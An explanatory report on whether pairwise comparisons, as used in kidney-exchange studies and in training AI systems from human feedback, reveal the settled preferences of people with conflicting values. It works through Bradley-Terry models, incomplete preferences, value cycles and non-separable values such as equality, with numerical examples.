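# Whether pairwise comparisons reveal the settled preferences of a person with conflicting values

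## What a pairwise comparison is taken to show

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two options and says which is better. Psychologists have used such comparisons since the 1920s to measure perceptions and attitudes, and designers of AI systems now use them to learn how people want an automated system to behave. For example, suppose two patients need a kidney and only one kidney is available. Patient A would gain twenty years of life from the transplant and has no dependent children. Patient B would gain ten years and has one dependent child. The patients are otherwise alike. The person making the comparison chooses which patient should get the kidney.

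Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, put questions of this kind to people recruited online. They described each patient by the decades of life to gain, number of dependent children, drinking before the diagnosis and past serious crimes. Each question was a forced choice, meaning that participants had to name one patient and had no button for "undecided" or "equal".

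Researchers usually treat a person's choice of Patient A over Patient B as evidence that the person has a single ranking of all patients, with A above B. This interpretation is more natural for someone who cares only about years of life than for someone who thinks both that ten years is an enormous amount to give up and that a child should not lose a parent. The second person has a value conflict: one of their values strongly favours one option and another strongly favours the other.

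### From answers to a decision rule

Designers could ask people directly for a number or a rule, but few people can say how many years of life a dependent child is worth, and a rule that sounds right in general may give results that its author never pictured. Lambert (2026) makes a similar case for comparisons in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from people's judgements. Lambert argues that nobody can write down a function that captures what makes an answer good, and that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. Designers could also ask for ratings, but a person who marks each patient from 1 to 5 has to use the scale the same way on the fiftieth question as on the first, whereas comparisons don't require a consistent scale. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on relative orderings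 and keep any ratings they collect as side information.

Kidney exchanges are the clearest example of how people's answers are turned into a working system. In these exchanges, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another, and committees often set the priorities ad hoc. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to derive the priorities from lay people's judgements instead.

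The researchers first asked 100 people which attributes of a patient ought to count. Age, health-related behaviour and general health were mentioned most often. The researchers dropped dependants, which came fourth with 18 mentions against 44 for general health, so the child in the example above would have made no difference. Two levels for each attribute gave eight imaginary patients and 28 possible pairs. Each of 289 new participants judged all 28 pairs, giving 8,092 answers. The researchers used these answers to estimate one score per type of patient, from 1 for a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank down to about 0.003 for a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission. They then added the scores to the matching algorithm as tie-breakers. The algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants that the pool allows, then picks the matching of that size with the highest total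 score.

The result is a decision rule, a policy that fixes an output for every case. In simulated exchanges, the rule matched the top type of patient with a kidney nearly twice as often as the bottom type, whereas the algorithm without scores matched about 62% of every type. Freedman and colleagues offered this as a proof of concept and advised against using these weights on real patients, but the logic is general. Participants judged only pairs of patients, never the rule itself, and deriving the rule from their judgements depends on a statistical model.

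### The Bradley-Terry model

R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published the model in 1952. It gives each option a score and makes the chance of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their scores. With d for the score of A minus the score of B, the logistic form is:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A difference of 0 gives 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, a difference of 2 about 88%, and a difference of −1 about 27%. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero. (The figures of 1 and 0.003 above belong to an equivalent multiplicative form of the model; their logarithms are the scores in this formula.)

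Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three patients and 100 imagined answers on each pair: 63 are for the first patient over the second, 72 for the first over the third, and 58 for the second over the third. With three scores, any two of the differences between them determine the third, and no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. In this case the best fit is close, predicting 64%, 71% and 59%.

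Their real survey pooled everybody's answers, which hides whether any one person was conflicted. A split of 63 to 37 could come from 63 people who are sure of one patient and 37 who are sure of the other. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) raises the related objection that the participants' preferences varied greatly while the analysis gave them a single set of scores. Conflict within one person can only show in a model of that person's own answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, fitted such a model for each participant. The model multiplies the difference between the two patients on each feature by that feature's weight, and d is the sum of the results. Suppose someone gives a weight of 2 to each extra decade of life and 1 to each dependent child. Patient A is ahead by one decade and behind by one child, so d is 2 −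 1 = 1, and the model predicts that this person will choose A 73% of the time. With weights of 1 and 1, d is 0 and the predicted chance of choosing A is 50%.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out the idea of inferring a scale from noisy comparisons in 1927, building on earlier work about how people perceive physical magnitudes. His model uses the curve of the normal distribution, while Bradley and Terry's uses the logistic curve. Both are score models, statistical models that give each option one number and make the chance of choosing it depend on the difference between the numbers. When people judge which of two objects is heavier, the objects have weights that anyone can check with a balance, but the only evidence for the scores of Patient A and Patient B is the answers people give.

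Anyone who reads a person's ranking off a fitted Bradley-Terry model therefore takes on four assumptions:

- Every pair can be ranked. Any two options have scores, so one score is higher or the two are equal, and there is no further possibility.
- The ranking is transitive: whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The model in fact demands more than this. If someone picks x over y 63% of the time and y over z 58% of the time, the figure for x over z has to be about 70%.
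- One number per option is enough. Years of life, children and everything else about a patient go into a single score, and that score stays the same whoever the other patient is.
- Inconsistency is random error around a fixed score. A person who picks A on Monday and B on Friday has the same scores on both days, and chance accounts for the difference.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) built a more general model than score models, in which a person judges decision rules by several values at once. They proved that score models correspond exactly to one special case of it. In that case, the person's judgment of a patient pair under each value doesn't depend on what the rule does with other pairs, and there is no distinct response for conflict or for indifference. They call these two restrictions potentially non-neutral, which seems fair because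 a designer who fits a score model adopts both, whether or not anyone has checked them against the person in question.

In the kidney exchange, the exact scores hardly mattered once the patient types were ranked. The top type scored more than four times as high as the runner-up, but Freedman and colleagues warn against reading this as four times the importance, since it reflects how rarely anyone picked another patient over the top one. When they replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, the algorithm produced almost the same matchings. The most important assumption is therefore that a ranking existed for the comparisons to reveal.

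### When a preference is settled

In this report, a preference is settled if it is stable, coherent and endorsed. It is stable if the person gives the same answer when asked again, coherent if it fits into a single ranking with their other answers, and endorsed if they stand by it on reflection. Choices alone can provide evidence of stability and coherence at most, because they don't show whether the person stands by them on reflection.

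A person's choices can be stable and still not fit any ranking. Someone might pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each nine times out of ten. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores for the three options are then equal, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair, when the actual rates are 90% and 10%.

Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who says one day that medical resources should go equally to all hospitals, and the next day that they should go wherever they treat the most patients, though nothing relevant has changed. Each day's answers might fit a coherent ranking, but an observer still could not tell which policy the doctor prefers, if either.

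Answers can pass the other two tests and still fail the test of endorsement. A participant with sixty pairs to get through might decide to look only at the years of life. The answers will repeat and fit a single ranking, but the participant may say afterwards that the child should have counted too. A person can also endorse opposite answers on different days, each for reasons that still seem good on the other day. Someone with conflicting values may well do this.

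### What mixed answers can mean

Suppose a person sees the question about Patients A and B ten times, mixed in with other questions, and picks A six times. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those ten answers scores A about 0.4 higher than B. There are at least four possible explanations for that difference.

One possibility is that the person has a definite view but made an error, such as misreading a line, losing concentration or hitting the wrong button. In one of their studies, Boerstler and colleagues used a window that asked participants to confirm each choice. Participants went back to change their choice in fewer than 2% of trials, even on the pairs that divided opinion, so hitting the wrong button is rare. The check would not catch someone who had misread the description, since that person would confirm the same choice.

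The person may instead be indifferent, meaning that nothing important favours either option. Flanigan and Si give the example of a runaway trolley that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. They contrast this with value conflict, as when a trolley will kill either one's mother or a thousand strangers. Indifference and value conflict can both leave a person without a decisive answer, which is commonly called indecision, but they have little else in common.

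A score difference near zero does not distinguish a person who is torn from one who hardly cares. In the earlier example, the person had weights of 1 and 1 for a decade of life and a dependent child, so d was 0 on the question about A and B. It would also be 0 for a torn person with weights of 4 and 4 and for a nearly indifferent person with weights of 0.1 and 0.1, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice for both. Other questions would distinguish them. If two patients differed only by one decade, the model would predict that the torn person chooses the longer life 98% of the time and the nearly indifferent person about 52% of the time. Keswani and colleagues measure the difficulty of a question by how close d is to zero, and describe zero as the point where there is no evidence for preferring either patient. That description is wrong for the torn person, who has a great deal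 of evidence on each side. Flanigan and Si avoid the problem by keeping separate tallies of the considerations for A and for B, which are both low when a person is indifferent but high and close together when the person is conflicted.

The remaining explanation is that the person changed their mind, perhaps choosing B in the first four sessions and A ever since. The order of the answers would show this, but most surveys for AI systems ask each person each question only once. A clear switch could still have different causes. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those that come from more reflection, from changes that come from tiredness or wandering attention, and point out that choices alone rarely show which has occurred.

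A designer should respond differently to error, indifference, a considered change of mind and value conflict. Averaging over many answers removes error. If the person is indifferent, either output will do. If they have changed their mind after consideration, the later answer is the one to follow. None of this helps with value conflict. A rule that picks A because the person chose A six times out of ten may do something they seriously object to, and they might prefer that somebody look at the case again.

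Conflicting values do not always produce inconsistent answers. A torn person who has to answer may adopt a tie-breaking habit, such as always going by years of life, and then give the same answer every time. Perfectly stable answers are compatible with all four assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, and also with a conflict hidden by the habit.

### Three positions on what lies behind the answers

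Researchers who accept all of this can still disagree about whether a preference exists for the answers to reveal. One position is that the preference exists before anyone asks and the answers measure it with noise. Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry model this way, with choices as "a noisy reflection" of underlying strengths. If so, errors should be more common when the two options are almost equally preferred and follow no other pattern, and asking more questions should make the estimate more accurate.

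A second position is that people construct their preferences while answering. Keswani and colleagues consider this possible, suggesting that people may start with a complicated way of choosing and simplify it as they go. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, also question whether people have the stable moral preferences that standard methods presuppose. On Lambert's account, some behavioural economists go further and treat preferences as a tool for describing behaviour rather than something people have. If people do construct their preferences while answering, wording, order and practice should all affect the answers, and asking more questions may change what the researcher set out to measure.

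According to the third position, preferences exist but are incomplete. For some pairs, the person neither prefers one option nor considers the two equal. Someone with incomplete preferences should answer many comparisons firmly and consistently, and decline to choose in the rest if the survey allows it. Repeating the comparisons they decline would not help, since they have no ranking to uncover. The same person can fit different positions on different questions. For example, they may have a fixed ranking of patients who differ only in the years they stand to gain, but no ranking of Patient A and Patient B.

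## Choice theory when values do not combine into one ranking

Someone who feels torn between Patient A and Patient B may still be able to rank them after some thought. Decision analysts have methods for turning conflicting values into a ranking, and economists usually count having such a ranking as part of being rational. Other economists and philosophers hold that some conflicts cannot be resolved by any amount of weighing.

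### Trading one value off against another

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard methods in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Their approach, multi-attribute utility theory, handles a conflict between values by working out how much of one value the person would give up for another. An analyst might ask how many years a childless patient would have to gain from a kidney to have exactly as strong a claim to it as Patient B, who would gain ten years and has one child. If the person answers 17, the child counts for seven years. Patient A, who would gain twenty years and has no child, then ranks above Patient B, though the person may still be sorry about Patient B's child.

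Doing this for every attribute gives a formula. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

V(patient) = w₁v₁(years) + w₂v₂(children) + …

Each v scores one attribute from 0 (worst level) to 1 (best), and each w is the importance of moving from worst to best on that attribute. The sum is valid only if the person's trade-offs between some attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. For example, if a child counts as much as seven years, that must hold whether or not the patient drinks. When this condition fails, Keeney and Raiffa offer more complicated formulas, which still give each patient a single number.

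On this view, a preference is the result of a person's weighing. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's requirement that the description of each option include "everything that matters to the agent". The comparison therefore already includes both the child and the years of life, and a conflict between them is only a stage in forming the preference.

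The method works only if the person can name a figure such as 17 years. Mandler (2025), in *Introduction: Marginal Utility Matters*, doubts that people usually can. In one of Mandler's examples, a person chooses between two jobs, one with a higher salary and a longer commute. The choice may become easy once they work out that the extra salary amounts to a trivial wage for the extra time spent driving. But they may still have no idea what wage would exactly compensate for the drive.

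The same could happen with the kidney if a person is sure that a dependent child counts for more than five years of a patient's life and less than fifteen, but can't narrow it down. Patient B's claim then equals that of a childless patient who would gain between 15 and 25 years. The person can confidently rank B below a childless patient who would gain 26 years and above one who would gain 14. Patient A would gain 20, which is inside the range, so the person has no ranking of A and B. Mandler describes one way such incomplete preferences arise. A person finds several rankings reasonable, here one for each exchange rate between five and fifteen years, and ranks two patients only when all of those rankings agree.

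Nineteenth-century economists had a reason to assume that the range always shrinks to a point. They thought that all goods deliver amounts of the same thing, pleasure, which a person can compare. According to Mandler, economists after the Second World War dropped the psychology but kept the ranking as an axiom, which left the axiom without support. When people say they can't decide, these economists usually make them choose and call the result their preference, as a forced-choice survey does.

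A good statistical fit also doesn't show that the person has definite exchange rates. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that a weighted sum rules out unranked pairs from the start. The weights fitted for the person above would therefore include an exact number of years per child.

### The small-improvement test

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, starts from the question of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, and it is hard to say who was better overall. Chang sorts philosophers' reactions to such cases into three groups. Epistemicists think one was more creative or they were exactly equal, but we don't know which. Incomparabilists think neither was better and they weren't equal, so even an omniscient judge could not compare them. Others think "better" is vague and there is no definite fact here, much as there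 may be no definite fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

Only epistemicists have reason to hope that more information will always produce a ranking. Wang uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be if he left, the choice would still seem hard, because the difficulty is in deciding how much each should count.

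Philosophers use the small-improvement test to distinguish an unranked pair from an exact tie. A blog post, *Parity of Value* (2007), lays out Chang's version, in which Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo. An imaginary Mozart+, slightly more creative than Mozart, is still not more creative than Michelangelo. If Mozart and Michelangelo had been equally creative, Mozart+ would have been more creative than Michelangelo, so the two artists can't have been equal.

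Suppose Patient A+ is just like Patient A but would gain 21 years from the kidney. Everyone who values years of life prefers A+ to A. Someone for whom being a child counts for exactly ten years is indifferent between A and B, so the extra year leads them to choose A+ over B. Someone for whom it counts for a range of five to fifteen years prefers A+ to A but can't rank either of them against B, because 21 is still between 15 and 25.

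This pattern is a problem for score models. Suppose that over many repetitions a person picks A over B half the time and A+ over A 98% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry model, A and B then have equal scores and A+ is about 3.9 higher than both, so the person should also pick A+ over B 98% of the time. A torn person might well stay close to 50%, in which case no set of scores would fit all three figures.

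The test can show that the person doesn't treat A and B as an exact tie, but it has limits. A single forced choice of B over A+ shows nothing, because the person had to pick somebody. Even if the person firmly states that "neither is better" in both comparisons, an epistemicist can reply that the person has a ranking but doesn't know it well enough to notice that one more year matters. The argument also depends on transitivity.

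Mandler has a separate reason for doubting that exact ties are common. When two people are choosing a film, each often tells the other to pick because they are "indifferent". But if preferences vary smoothly and more of a good thing is always better, exact ties should be rare, just as two people rarely have exactly the same height. Mandler concludes that many of the people who say this can't rank the films. The argument is weaker for a survey that describes patients by a few whole numbers, where exact ties could be more common. It also doesn't cover people who don't care about films.

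Chang herself rejects incomparability. She thinks Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared, and stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Her argument imagines a very bad artist, Talentlessi, who is plainly worse than Michelangelo, and improves him in small steps, all in one respect, until he is as good as Mozart. If no small step of this kind could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo. Critics dispute that premise, as *Parity and Comparability* does, and Chang admits that her reasoning resembles the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time.

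Parity is important to Chang because she thinks a person can justify choosing one option over another only if the two are comparable. The difference between parity and incomparability matters little for interpreting survey answers, because in both cases a higher score for option A does not mean that the person judges A to be better.

### Choosing without a best option

People may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging their options. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls this "decisional inescapability" and lowers the standard for a reasonable choice from best to maximal. An option is best if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. When the person can't rank patients A and B, neither is best but both are maximal, so choosing either is reasonable. Sen's 2016 lecture *Reason and Justice* adds that reasoning can properly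 end with a maximal option, even if the person has found no best one.

Some gaps in a person's ranking close with more thought. In the lecture slides *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray explains Sen's distinction between tentative incompleteness, where the person hasn't yet made up their mind about two options, and assertive incompleteness, where they deny that the two can be compared. Asking again after a week of reflection could help in the tentative case.

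Isaac Levi gives a stricter rule in *Hard Choices* (1986). For a person with an unresolved conflict between values, an option is admissible only if it comes out best under at least one weighting they haven't ruled out. Suppose three patients are scored from 0 to 100 on two values, years of life and family. The first patient scores 100 on years of life and 0 on family, the second scores 0 and 100, and the third scores 40 on both. Whatever the weights, either the first or the second patient has a weighted average of at least 50, while the third always has 40. Levi's rule therefore excludes choosing the third patient, while Sen's allows it because neither of the other patients scores higher on both values.

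However, the third patient is a better choice than the first whenever years of life have a weight below 0.4, and a better choice than the second whenever that weight is above 0.6. So a person following Levi's rule could choose the third patient in both pairwise comparisons and still refuse to choose that patient from all three. If Levi is right, even a complete record of which options a person finds acceptable in pairwise comparisons does not determine what they would accept from a longer list.

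Choosing freely between unranked options can also produce a cycle. The person with the range of five to fifteen years picks A+ over A because A+ is better. They don't rank B against either A or A+, and happen to pick A over B and B over A+. Their answers violate transitivity, though their preferences don't, and they never chose a patient they consider worse. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, showed that choices like these can be rational. A Bradley-Terry model would give all three options in this cycle equal scores, losing the only ranking the person was sure about, A+ over A.

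The standard argument against intransitivity is that it makes people exploitable. In a money pump, as *Money-Pump Arguments* explains, someone pays for a thing they could have kept for free, even though they knew the offers in advance. A person who really prefers x to y, y to z and z to x will pay for each swap and end up back where they started. Unranked options carry a milder version of this danger. A hospital that has assigned the kidney to A+ could reassign it to B and then to A, which is worse than the original assignment. An easy defence is to refuse any swap that isn't a definite improvement. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues on these grounds that people can violate the usual axioms without harm. Someone who follows this policy will keep whichever of A+ and B came first, so their choices will depend on the starting point.

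A survey about imaginary patients has no starting point, and the person may pick at random. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that someone forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a system that learns from the answers, since they may choose differently when the pair comes up again. Nishimura and Ok (2018) point out that if a theory counts forced answers on hard pairs as preferences, transitivity fails, but if it counts only the easy pairs, the ranking has gaps. They propose keeping two relations for each person, one for the easy comparisons and one for everything the person would choose if pressed.

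A tie-breaking habit keeps a person's answers consistent even where their preferences have gaps. *Choices without preferences*, a 2025 article in *Psychological Review*, separates evaluating the options from implementing a choice, and shows that an arbitrary policy applied consistently is a sensible way to act on incomplete preferences. Another such policy, which Mandler discusses, is to judge each option by its worst case. The person with the range of five to fifteen years might use the bottom of the range, count Patient B as equal to 15 childless years, and so choose A every time. If they treat all patients this way, their answers will fit a single ranking in which a child is worth exactly five years, even though they believed only that a child was worth more than five.

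### Three values in a cycle

A different way to handle a conflict is to let one value decide each question. Consider three patients and a person who cares equally about years of life, dependent children and drinking:

| | Years to gain | Dependent children | Drinks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient x | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Patient y | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Patient z | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The ranking is x > y > z by years of life, y > z > x by children, and z > x > y by drinking, where less is better. Each time the person sees a pair, one of the three values comes to mind at random and determines the answer.

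Two of the three values favour x over y (years and drinking), two favour y over z (years and children), and two favour z over x (children and drinking). The person therefore chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x, each two times in three. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with values in place of voters.

Suppose the person judges each pair 30 times. Patient x wins 20 times against y and 10 times against z, for a total of 30 wins in 60 comparisons. Patients y and z also win 30 each. A Bradley-Terry model fits these answers best when each patient's expected number of wins equals the actual number. Equal scores meet this condition because they give each patient 30 expected wins in 60 comparisons. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, although the person chooses one patient over the other 67% of the time. Asking 3,000 times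 instead of 30 would give the same scores with more confidence.

The person has a definite reason for every answer. Comparing the observed percentages with the model's predictions would reveal that something was wrong, but looking at the scores alone would not.

The cycle also doesn't mean that the person has intransitive preferences, since each of the three rankings is transitive. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, make this point about people who sometimes follow one ranking and sometimes another, and argue that researchers still lack clear evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals. A transitive ranking can include at most two of the three preferences x over y, y over z and z over x. So if the person draws a ranking with the same probabilities for every question, the rates at which they make these three choices can add up to at most 2.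 Here they add up to exactly 2. For someone who makes each of the three choices nine times in ten, the rates add up to 2.7, which no such mixture of transitive rankings can explain.

One possible explanation is majority counting. A person who checks all three values and picks the option that most of them favor will choose x over y, y over z and z over x every time, so the three choice rates add up to 3.

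Keeney and Raiffa would object that both people are handling their values badly, because they use only the order of the patients on each value and ignore how far apart the patients are. If the two people asked themselves how much thirty years matters compared with two children, they would get a ranking. This criticism is fair for anyone who can answer that question. The example still shows what the scores leave out when somebody compares patients by order alone, whether or not they should.

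### A conflict that looks like indifference

The second example uses only two rankings. One of the person's values ranks the options x, y, z, and another ranks them z, y, x. Each value determines half of the person's answers. The two rankings order every pair in opposite ways, so the person chooses each option in a pair 50% of the time.

Someone who is indifferent among all three options and answers at random would also choose each option in a pair 50% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model gives equal scores in both cases and predicts the choice rates perfectly, so checking the fit does not reveal the problem as it did in the first example. Collecting more answers would not help, because the underlying pairwise choice rates are the same in both cases.

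The conflicted person's answers may differ from the indifferent person's in other ways, depending on how long the conflicted person applies each value. If they draw a value afresh for every question, each answer is an independent coin toss, and the full list of answers looks just like the indifferent person's. If they apply one value for a whole session, their answers within that session never form a cycle, though they may reverse every answer in the next session.

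| | Choice rate on every pair | Chance that one answer on each of the three pairs forms a cycle | Choice from all three options at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent throughout | 50% | 25% | each a third of the time |
| Conflicted, new value for each question | 50% | 25% | x half the time, z half the time, never y |
| Conflicted, one value per session | 50% | 0% | x half the time, z half the time, never y |

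The 25% arises because three coin tosses have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles. So even someone with no preferences who answers by coin toss gives a transitive set of three answers 75% of the time. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) similarly warn against inferring too much from a shortage of cycles, because several random procedures produce answers that are transitive most of the time, and an observer could mistake them for a fixed ranking with occasional errors.

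The last column of the table shows that the two people can be told apart by offering all three options at once, which a pairwise survey never does. The conflicted person never picks y, because it is second on both rankings. Even so, y might be a good output for this person if they would welcome it as a compromise, or a bad one if they would see it as failing both of their values. A designer who sees only equal scores has no way to know that this question arises.

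### Explaining choices by several rankings

If people follow different rankings at different times, several rankings might explain their choices better than one. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) study such explanations in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, for someone who chooses one option from every possible menu. A set of rankings explains the choices if each chosen option is top of its menu on at least one of the rankings. An explanation is more informative when it needs fewer rankings.

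In one example, a diner picks chicken when the menu has steak and chicken, but steak when the menu also has frog's legs. No single ranking fits both choices, but they can be explained by two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner may not be conflicted at all, since frog's legs could be a sign of a good kitchen. Another example is closer to a value conflict. A person picks the most moral option unless it would require too much sacrifice, and otherwise picks the most selfish one. This also takes two rankings.

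Kalai and colleagues then describe a person similar to this second one, who picks the most moral option if it meets a moral threshold and otherwise picks the most selfish one. This person consults the same two values, but their choices fit a single ranking. Options that meet the threshold come first, in order of morality, and the rest follow in order of self-interest. A person's choices can therefore show no sign of a conflict between two values, depending on the rule they use to switch between them.

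The method's weakness is that N − 1 rankings can explain any pattern of choices among N options. To see why, suppose b is an option the person does not choose from the full menu. For each of the other options, there is a ranking with that option first and b second. If the person chooses something other than b from a menu, the ranking with that choice first explains it. If they choose b, the menu must be missing at least one option, and the ranking with the missing option first makes b the best available option. Kalai and colleagues also prove that as N grows, nearly all possible patterns of choice need the full N − 1 rankings. It is therefore informative when a handful of rankings explains choices from many menus, because choices made at random would rarely fit so few.

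With pairwise comparisons, this protection disappears. Whichever option a person picks from a pair, it is higher in either a given ranking or the reverse of that ranking. Two rankings are therefore enough to explain every possible set of pairwise answers, including random ones. To get a theory that could turn out to be false, a researcher has to add an assumption about when each ranking applies. Regenwetter and colleagues, for example, assume that the rankings are drawn in the same way for every question, and this assumption produces the limit of 2 above.

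Switching between values may also be the wrong way to model conflict. Kalai and colleagues apply their method to a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale, and find that explaining the voter's choices takes almost as many rankings as there are candidates. They suggest a better explanation is that the voter has two opposed rankings and tries to balance them in every choice. A person who is torn over the kidney may similarly be weighing both the child and the years of life throughout. If so, a model in which a single value determines each answer would describe the answers without describing the conflict.

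### What else to observe

Economists disagree about whether choices alone can separate indifference from an inability to rank. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that they can if the observer knows every option the person would be willing to choose from each menu. Someone who is indifferent between A and B would accept either. If the menu also included A+, an improved version of A, they would accept only A+, since it is better than A and so better than B. Someone who can't rank A and B would also accept either at first, but once A+ was added they would accept A+ or B, because A+ is better than A but still can't be ranked against B. Collecting such data means letting people select more than one option, as *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) did.

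Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, holds that one-off choices can't distinguish indifference from the lack of a ranking. An observer could explain the same choices by saying that the second person is indifferent between A and B and also between A+ and B, and that this indifference isn't transitive. Sequences of trades can reveal the difference, because swapping unranked options can leave a person worse off, while swapping truly equal ones never does. The dispute is partly about words. Anyone who insists that indifference be transitive can use the small-improvement test, and most people who call two options "equal" probably mean something that strong.

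The most direct change to a survey like those in the kidney studies is to let people decline to choose. In Gerasimou's (2015) theory, a person chooses an option only if no available option is better and at least one is worse. A person who can't rank A and B therefore declines to choose when those are the only options. If the survey adds a patient who is like A but would gain only 19 years, A is better than that patient, so the person may choose A. If the person can rank every pair, the theory reduces to ordinary rational choice. However, declining doesn't by itself show that a person can't rank the options. An indifferent person may decline because the question isn't worth their time, and a person with a clear view may decline because they don't want to be the one who decides, a motive that Sen's theory allows for.

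Improving A slightly, to A+, helps distinguish these cases. Someone who declined to choose between A and B but readily takes A+ over B was probably close to indifferent. If they keep declining until the childless patient would gain 26 years, the range of improvements they declined is a rough measure of how much is unresolved. The improvement has to be large enough for the person to notice and care about, because a trivial one may not move someone who is merely bored.

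People can also say why they hesitated, and only a conflicted person should be able to name an important consideration on each side. Their reasons can also show when each value determines their choice, which the several-rankings models can't recover from pairwise answers. People may make up reasons to suit an answer they have already given, so it is better to ask for the considerations on both sides before asking for the choice, though this may change which patient they pick.

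## Formal results on values that concern a whole decision rule

The conflicting values in the examples so far, such as years of life and dependent children, concern the two patients being compared. People also care about the overall pattern of a system's decisions. Someone who chose the healthier patient in every pair in Freedman and colleagues' survey might still object that the resulting rule favoured healthy patients too heavily, but respondents only compared pairs.

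Flanigan and Si examine what happens to such objections when a designer learns a decision rule from single-case comparisons, in which a person chooses which of two outputs the rule should give in one case. Their results on this question are theorems and small worked examples, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

### Values that rank whole rules

In this model, a person holds several values, which Flanigan and Si call priorities. Each value ranks all possible decision rules from best to worst, and has a weight for its importance to the person. Some values are simple, such as saving as many people as possible. Others concern how the rule behaves across cases:

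- Egalitarianism: nobody should receive too little in the long run.
- Proportionality: each group should get a certain share of the total benefit.
- Equal treatment: the rule should treat two people alike if they differ only in a protected characteristic such as race.

These values make a single-case comparison hard to answer, because the question doesn't say what the rule does in all the other cases. The rule's behaviour in those other cases is called the background. Suppose the question is whether Patient A or Patient B should get a kidney. For each value and each background, there is a gap between the two answers:

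gap = value of the rule that picks A here − value of the rule that picks B here

The two rules are identical in every other case. For each value, the person combines the gaps over all possible backgrounds into one number, for example by averaging them. They then multiply each number by that value's weight, add up the results, and favour A if the total is positive.

A value is separable if the gap is the same for every background. Someone who wants the system to save as many years of life as possible holds a separable value, because choosing a patient who would gain twenty years over one who would gain ten adds ten years to the total whatever happens elsewhere. Both the direction and the size of the gap must stay the same. If extra years mattered less as the system saved more, this person would still always favour the patient with more to gain, but the strength of that preference would depend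 on the background.

By the theorem mentioned earlier, score models are the special case in which every value is separable and the person always resolves conflicts between values. For the proof, one can start from any set of scores and define a single value that assigns each rule the sum of its outputs' scores. Changing one output changes only one term of the sum, so this value is separable and its gaps are the score differences. Conversely, given any set of separable values, one can pick a background and score each output by the weighted value of the rule that gives that output in this case. The choice of background doesn't matter, because the gaps are the same for all of them.

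The theorem also shows that designers can safely build a rule one case at a time if all values are separable. Each case then contributes separately to the rule's overall value, so picking the highest-scoring output in every case gives the best possible rule. Without separability, this method can produce a very poor rule even if the scores fit the person's answers perfectly.

### An equality value that leaves no trace

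Flanigan and Si demonstrate this with two goods and two recipients. Suppose a rule has to assign two food parcels, each to either Ana or Ben, who would benefit equally from them. The person answering the questions is related to Ana. Three values that this person might hold rate the possible rules as follows:

| Rule | Equality | Family | Shares of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parcels to Ana | 0 | 1 | −0.32 |
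| One parcel each (either way round) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.02 |
| Both parcels to Ben | 0 | 0 | −0.72 |

Equality depends on how much the worse-off recipient gets, and family depends on the fraction of parcels that go to Ana. The last column is for the second example below.

Suppose a person who gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1 is asked who should get the first parcel. If the second parcel goes to Ben, giving the first to Ana produces an even split, so the equality gap is +1 in her favour. If the second parcel goes to Ana, giving her the first as well leaves Ben with nothing, so the gap is −1. The average equality gap is 0, and the family gap is +0.5 in both situations. The weighted total is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 in favour of Ana.

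The same calculation applies to the second parcel. The person leans towards Ana on both questions, so a learning system that assumes separable values infers that they want to favour family and gives Ana both parcels. By the person's own weights, that rule is worth 0.1 and an even split 0.95. The rule's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best rule, is therefore 0.85. The worst rule, giving both parcels to Ben, has a regret of 0.95.

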